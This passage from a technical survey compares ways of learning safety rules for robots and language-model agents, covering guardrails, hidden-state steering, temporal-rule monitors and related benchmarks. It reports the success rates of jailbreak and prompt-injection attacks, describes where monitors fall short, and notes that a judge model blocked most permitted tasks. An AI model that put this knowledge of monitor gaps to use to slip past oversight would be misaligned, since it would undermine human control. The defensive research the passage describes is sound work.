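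A large number of test trajectories can also be misleading. Cho and colleagues tested transfer on the peg task with 20,000 trajectories, but these came from only five learned constraints. More trajectories would give a more precise violation rate for those five, but would not help much in estimating how often the learner produces a bad constraint. Results can differ greatly between training runs, as they did for SafeQIL on the button task, where the average cost was 70 with a standard deviation of 73 across three runs.

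Statistics can't correct for a biased procedure. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a protocol in which researchers write down the success criteria before the test and someone else scores the runs. They also match the starting conditions, alternate between policies without the operator knowing which is running, and report counts instead of percentages. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) shows why the counts matter. If one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 runs and another in 11 of 17, there is an 11% probability that the second is better. More runs with the same success rates would lower that probability.

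### How to compare the two families fairly

Few studies, if any, test an inferred formula against a learned safety value function on the same task, with the same data and perception. The ILCL experiments come close, because all the methods received the same features. But none of the baselines learned a safety value function, and the rules favoured methods that keep track of the past. The 2022 benchmark has the opposite bias, because its constraints are limits on the current position, speed or distance, so keeping track of the past gives a formula no advantage.

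Comparing the two approaches directly would conflate different problems, since a formula states a rule, while a value function determines whether the agent can still obey one. A fairer test would compare two ways of learning the rule and use the same method to enforce it. One version would infer a formula and track progress with an automaton. The other would train a failure classifier with a memory of past observations. The same algorithm would then learn a value function from each. A third version would use the true rule, to show how many violations come from enforcement alone.

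Several things would have to be the same for both learners:

- **Demonstrations.** This includes any unsafe recordings. Zhang and colleagues point out that their main baseline, unlike their own method, needs a second dataset from policies that may break the constraint.
- **Features.** If the formula receives measured distances and the classifier receives images, the test mostly compares a distance sensor with a camera.
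- **Failure labels.** A hundred runs of 25 steps provide 100 labels if people judge whole runs, but 2,500 if they judge every step.
- **Dynamics.** Both learners need the same simulator or world model and the same number of practice runs. Violations during practice should count as a separate result.
- **Computing budget.** This should include the time spent tuning settings, and both versions should use the same reinforcement learning algorithm.

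The choice of tasks could still determine the result. One task should depend on the past, such as staying clear of blue until reaching green, and another on momentum, such as stopping before a wall. A third should involve a failure with no ready-made measurement, such as a spill. Changing the car's brakes after training would test whether each learner had learned the rule or only the demonstrator's limits. The experiment would need to be repeated with several independently collected sets of demonstrations, because a single set might happen to contain the one example a learner needs.

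## How do the two approaches carry over to language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, which are software functions that do things like look up an order or make a payment. Its state is the conversation so far, plus its tool calls and their results. Each action is a piece of text or a tool call.

The dynamics of a language model's text are simpler than a robot's, because each new state is the old text with one more token (a word or part of a word) at the end. But the harm usually happens outside the text, in a bank account or a customer database, and there is no agreed model of how users, websites and other software will respond. Companies can log large numbers of agent runs, but the logs show what the agent did, including its mistakes, rather than what a careful expert would have done.

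### A safety value learned from text

Guardrails check a language model's inputs or outputs, and most refuse when they detect something harmful. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, point out that refusing isn't always safe. If a car is heading toward an obstacle and the agent driving it refuses to act, the car hits the obstacle. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a safety filter that replaces an unsafe action with a safer one.

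ReGuard is a separate one-billion-parameter language model, so it needs no access to the weights of the agent it protects. A language model normally computes a score for every token it could write next. Pandya and colleagues retrain the model so that these scores become safety values, using the discounted safety Bellman equation on the model's internal representation of the text. The margin changes only when a whole action has taken effect, so they discount once per action, not once per token. ReGuard allows an action if the action's value is above zero and otherwise substitutes its own safest action.

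The failure labels come from simulators, not from demonstrations. In the driving tasks, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and in a shopping task it is the budget minus the cost of the items in the cart. So people wrote the rules, and ReGuard learned how early an agent must act to obey them.

#### Driving, shopping and giving advice

In the main task, a car moves at constant speed past two obstacles. The model reads a text description of distances and angles and chooses left, straight or right. The table shows how often each model reached the goal when it did all the steering. Two of the models learned from grades for single actions rather than from the eventual outcome.

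| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy given the true positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Trained on single actions, graded by that policy | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on single actions, graded by a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard had trained on this task, while GPT-5 and GPT-4o had only a prompt. Current models might do much better. ReGuard also made dangerous errors, classifying as safe 44% of the actions that led to failure despite its attempts to recover.

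Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a filter for other language models. They compared it with a version of LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier, that they had retrained to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate failure. The classifier had the lowest failure rate, but only because it could stop the simulation just before a crash, and it didn't help the agents reach the goal more often. Success did not improve much even when the classifier could hand over to the driver that had reached the goal 81.9% of the time on its own, because good steering often can't prevent a crash that is one step away. ReGuard had the highest success rate with every agent because it had learned to detect the unsafe set and not just the failure set.

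The shopping task also has an unsafe set. The agent has to get a cart below $50 before checkout and can remove at most five items. If it has two removals left and the cart would still cost $60 without its two most expensive items, overspending is already unavoidable. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and the small model from which ReGuard was trained succeeded with five, but eight carts are too few to establish a difference.

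In the last task, ReGuard advised a simulated driver played by another language model. ReGuard was given the correct steering choice and only had to persuade the driver. When it advised only against intended actions it judged unsafe, the driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver who listened only to urgent advice, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, and ReGuard learned to stress the danger and write its instruction in capitals.

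Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and they list the need for a reliable simulator as a limitation. The consequences of sending an email are harder to simulate than the total of a shopping cart.

### Safety boundaries inside a language model

Other methods draw a boundary in the language model's own hidden states, the vectors it computes while reading and writing. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, start from the result of Lindner and colleagues that a mixture of safe demonstrators is also safe. The set of such mixtures has flat sides, so they look for a region with flat sides among the hidden states. A state with features f is inside if

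φ_k · f ≤ ξ_k for every side k,

where training chooses the weights φ_k and the limits ξ_k. Lindner and colleagues' guarantee does not carry over, because the new method fits its boundary to text labelled safe or unsafe instead of using the behaviour of safe demonstrators.

Before each token, the method checks whether the current hidden state is inside the region and, if not, moves it to a nearby point inside. Chen and colleagues tested this against nine ways of tricking a model into giving harmful answers, after training on examples of the three most effective. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.3% for Llama 2, from 55.8% to 3.3% for Ministral and from 27.6% to 11.8% for Qwen2. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. However, Ministral's answers became incoherent under many attacks, so some of the improvement may be because incoherent answers don't count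 as harmful.

This method classifies failures and applies a correction. Unlike a safety value function, its training does not calculate whether a safe continuation still exists, though a hidden state may contain signs of what the model is about to write, which the boundary can pick up. As with the image encoders, accuracy was a poor guide to usefulness. An ordinary neural network classified Llama 2's states more accurately (97% compared with 91%) but gave weaker protection when used for steering.

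Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, add the missing lookahead with a safety value function over hidden states. They leave the model alone while the value stays above a threshold. When it falls below, they try small random changes to the hidden state and apply the one that gives the highest value. *BarrierSteer* (2026) instead treats a learned classifier as a control barrier function, which limits how quickly the hidden state may approach the boundary. The boundary's shape is also an open question. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) reports that a cone-shaped boundary tends to work better than one with flat sides for kinds of harm whose hidden states point in similar directions.

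### Temporal rules over tool calls

Suppose a customer-service agent must not make a payment before it has checked the customer's identity. As a formula, this rule is "always (if payment, then an identity check at some earlier step)". A monitor only has to record whether the check has happened, and it can enforce the rule by blocking the payment if it hasn't.

The hard part is defining what counts as a check. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar rule for viewing an order. The agent must already have looked up the customer, the lookup must have succeeded, and that customer must own the order. Without the last condition, a person could identify themselves correctly and then view someone else's order.

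The Agent-C system checks each tool call as the model generates it and makes the model try again if the call would break a rule. In simulated shop and airline conversations, it raised the share of rule-abiding behaviour from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Agent-C is designed to reach 100%, so the increase in the share of tasks completed while following the rules is more informative. That share rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

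*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) compares such rules with two common alternatives on 280 customer-service tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper's system, ContrAgent, turns each formula into an automaton.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure written in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
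| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The judge blocked as many forbidden tasks as ContrAgent did, but it also blocked most of the permitted ones. However, the benchmark describes its procedures in a structured form, which makes them easier to turn into formulas than an ordinary policy document.

#### Who supplies the rules

None of the rules behind these results come from demonstrations. Developers write Agent-C's rules or have a language model translate them from text, and ContrAgent's come from the benchmark's written procedures. In *VIGIL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) translate the instructions that come with agent add-ons into rules. Their monitor detected 95.8% of the violations in 152 labelled runs, and about one in ten of its alarms was false. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) also use a language model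 to extract rules from an agent's instructions, and they tell it to leave out any constraint the text does not state.

Xiao and colleagues learned some rules from recordings of attacks that hide instructions to the agent in an email or web page. With GPT-4o, 47.7% of the attacks succeeded without a defence, 11.1% with rules written without knowledge of the attacks, and 0.8% with the learned rules. The 0.8% result is weak evidence of how well the learned rules would stop new attacks, because Xiao and colleagues tested them on the same recordings they had learned them from.

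#### What the log has to contain

A monitor can check a rule only against what the log records. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, ran a formal monitor on logs from existing benchmarks and found that the logs rarely record approvals and never record times. If a log contains no approvals, the rule "every payment needs an earlier approval" flags every payment, as a simple list of risky tools could. The monitor is useful only if the log contains the relevant history and the agent's environment can't falsify it. Learning also depends on the log, since no method can infer an approval rule from logs without approvals.

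### Learning from agent logs

Few systems, if any, infer a temporal rule for a language-model agent from safe demonstrations alone. The closest is probably the system in *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026). During a trial phase, users give the agent only legitimate requests, and the system turns the recorded tool calls into an access policy for each tool. The recordings contain no violations, so the policy has the same problem as in the first section, which is that unfamiliar behaviour may be safe.

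*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns an automaton from ordinary logs, including failed runs. The automaton has a starting state and one state for each type of step, and its arrows show which steps have followed which. The automata for twelve datasets had between 7 and 43 states. An automaton built from the runs of four language models could completely replay each model's runs, which suggests that the tools and prompts shape this structure more than the model does.

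However, such an automaton keeps track of only the last step. Suppose the logs contain many runs of "check identity, look up order, pay" and many of "look up order, reply". The automaton then also accepts "look up order, pay", which skips the identity check. It describes agents' usual behavior rather than the rules they must follow. When the runs were also labeled as successes or failures, features from the automaton helped predict failure. In the best case, a failed run got a higher risk score than a successful one 94% of the time. But failure here means not completing the task, which may be harmless.

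#### Predicting violations with a Markov chain

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. In one example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Experts define the unsafe states and the conditions that describe a situation, such as "stove on" and "agent in the kitchen". The system then counts how often one situation follows another. If the stove comes on in 31 of 184 recorded steps from one situation, the estimated probability is about 17%.

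From these probabilities P, it calculates the chance S(s) of staying safe from state s:

S(s) = 0 if s is unsafe, and otherwise the sum of P(s′ | s) S(s′) over the next states s′.

For an agent that can run forever, S is the largest solution of this equation. If S(s) falls below a threshold, the system warns the agent or stops it. Like many of the risk critics described earlier, S estimates what the agent will probably do, not whether a safe course of action still exists.

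In simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the original task completion. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but fewer tasks were completed than with warnings. In a driving simulator that did not use a language model, the average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.8 seconds across seven scenarios at the loosest threshold. The theory guarantees a limit on the error in the estimated probabilities if there are enough recordings, but the driving models used only 30 per scenario, far fewer than the guarantee requires.

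#### Learning from corrections

Other systems learn rules from feedback that includes violations. In *LogicGuard* (2025), Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo have one language model read another's complete runs in Minecraft and propose new temporal-logic constraints after failed or inefficient attempts. *AutoSpec* (2026) starts from existing rules and uses runs labelled safe or unsafe to find which conditions need changing. Its revised rules reached F1 scores of 0.98 for agents that run code and 0.93 for agents in simulated physical environments.

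*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model propose rules such as "refuse to send confidential data outside the organisation", based on feedback about which actions were acceptable. A program rejects any set of rules that gives contradictory answers. A new rule takes effect only after enough labelled cases support it. For example, if every error rate is equally likely at first, ten supporting cases and no contradictions still leave a 5% chance that the rule is wrong more than 24% of the time. Reducing that 24% to 5% takes 58 supporting cases, again with no contradictions.

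On the actions its rules covered, VEPA reached F1 scores of 0.81 and 0.76 on two benchmarks, compared with 0.79 and 0.67 for the best alternative. By the end, the rules covered 80% to 89% of new actions across three benchmarks. But each rule evaluates one action at a time, so VEPA could learn "no payment before identity is checked" only if the record of the payment already showed whether the check had taken place.
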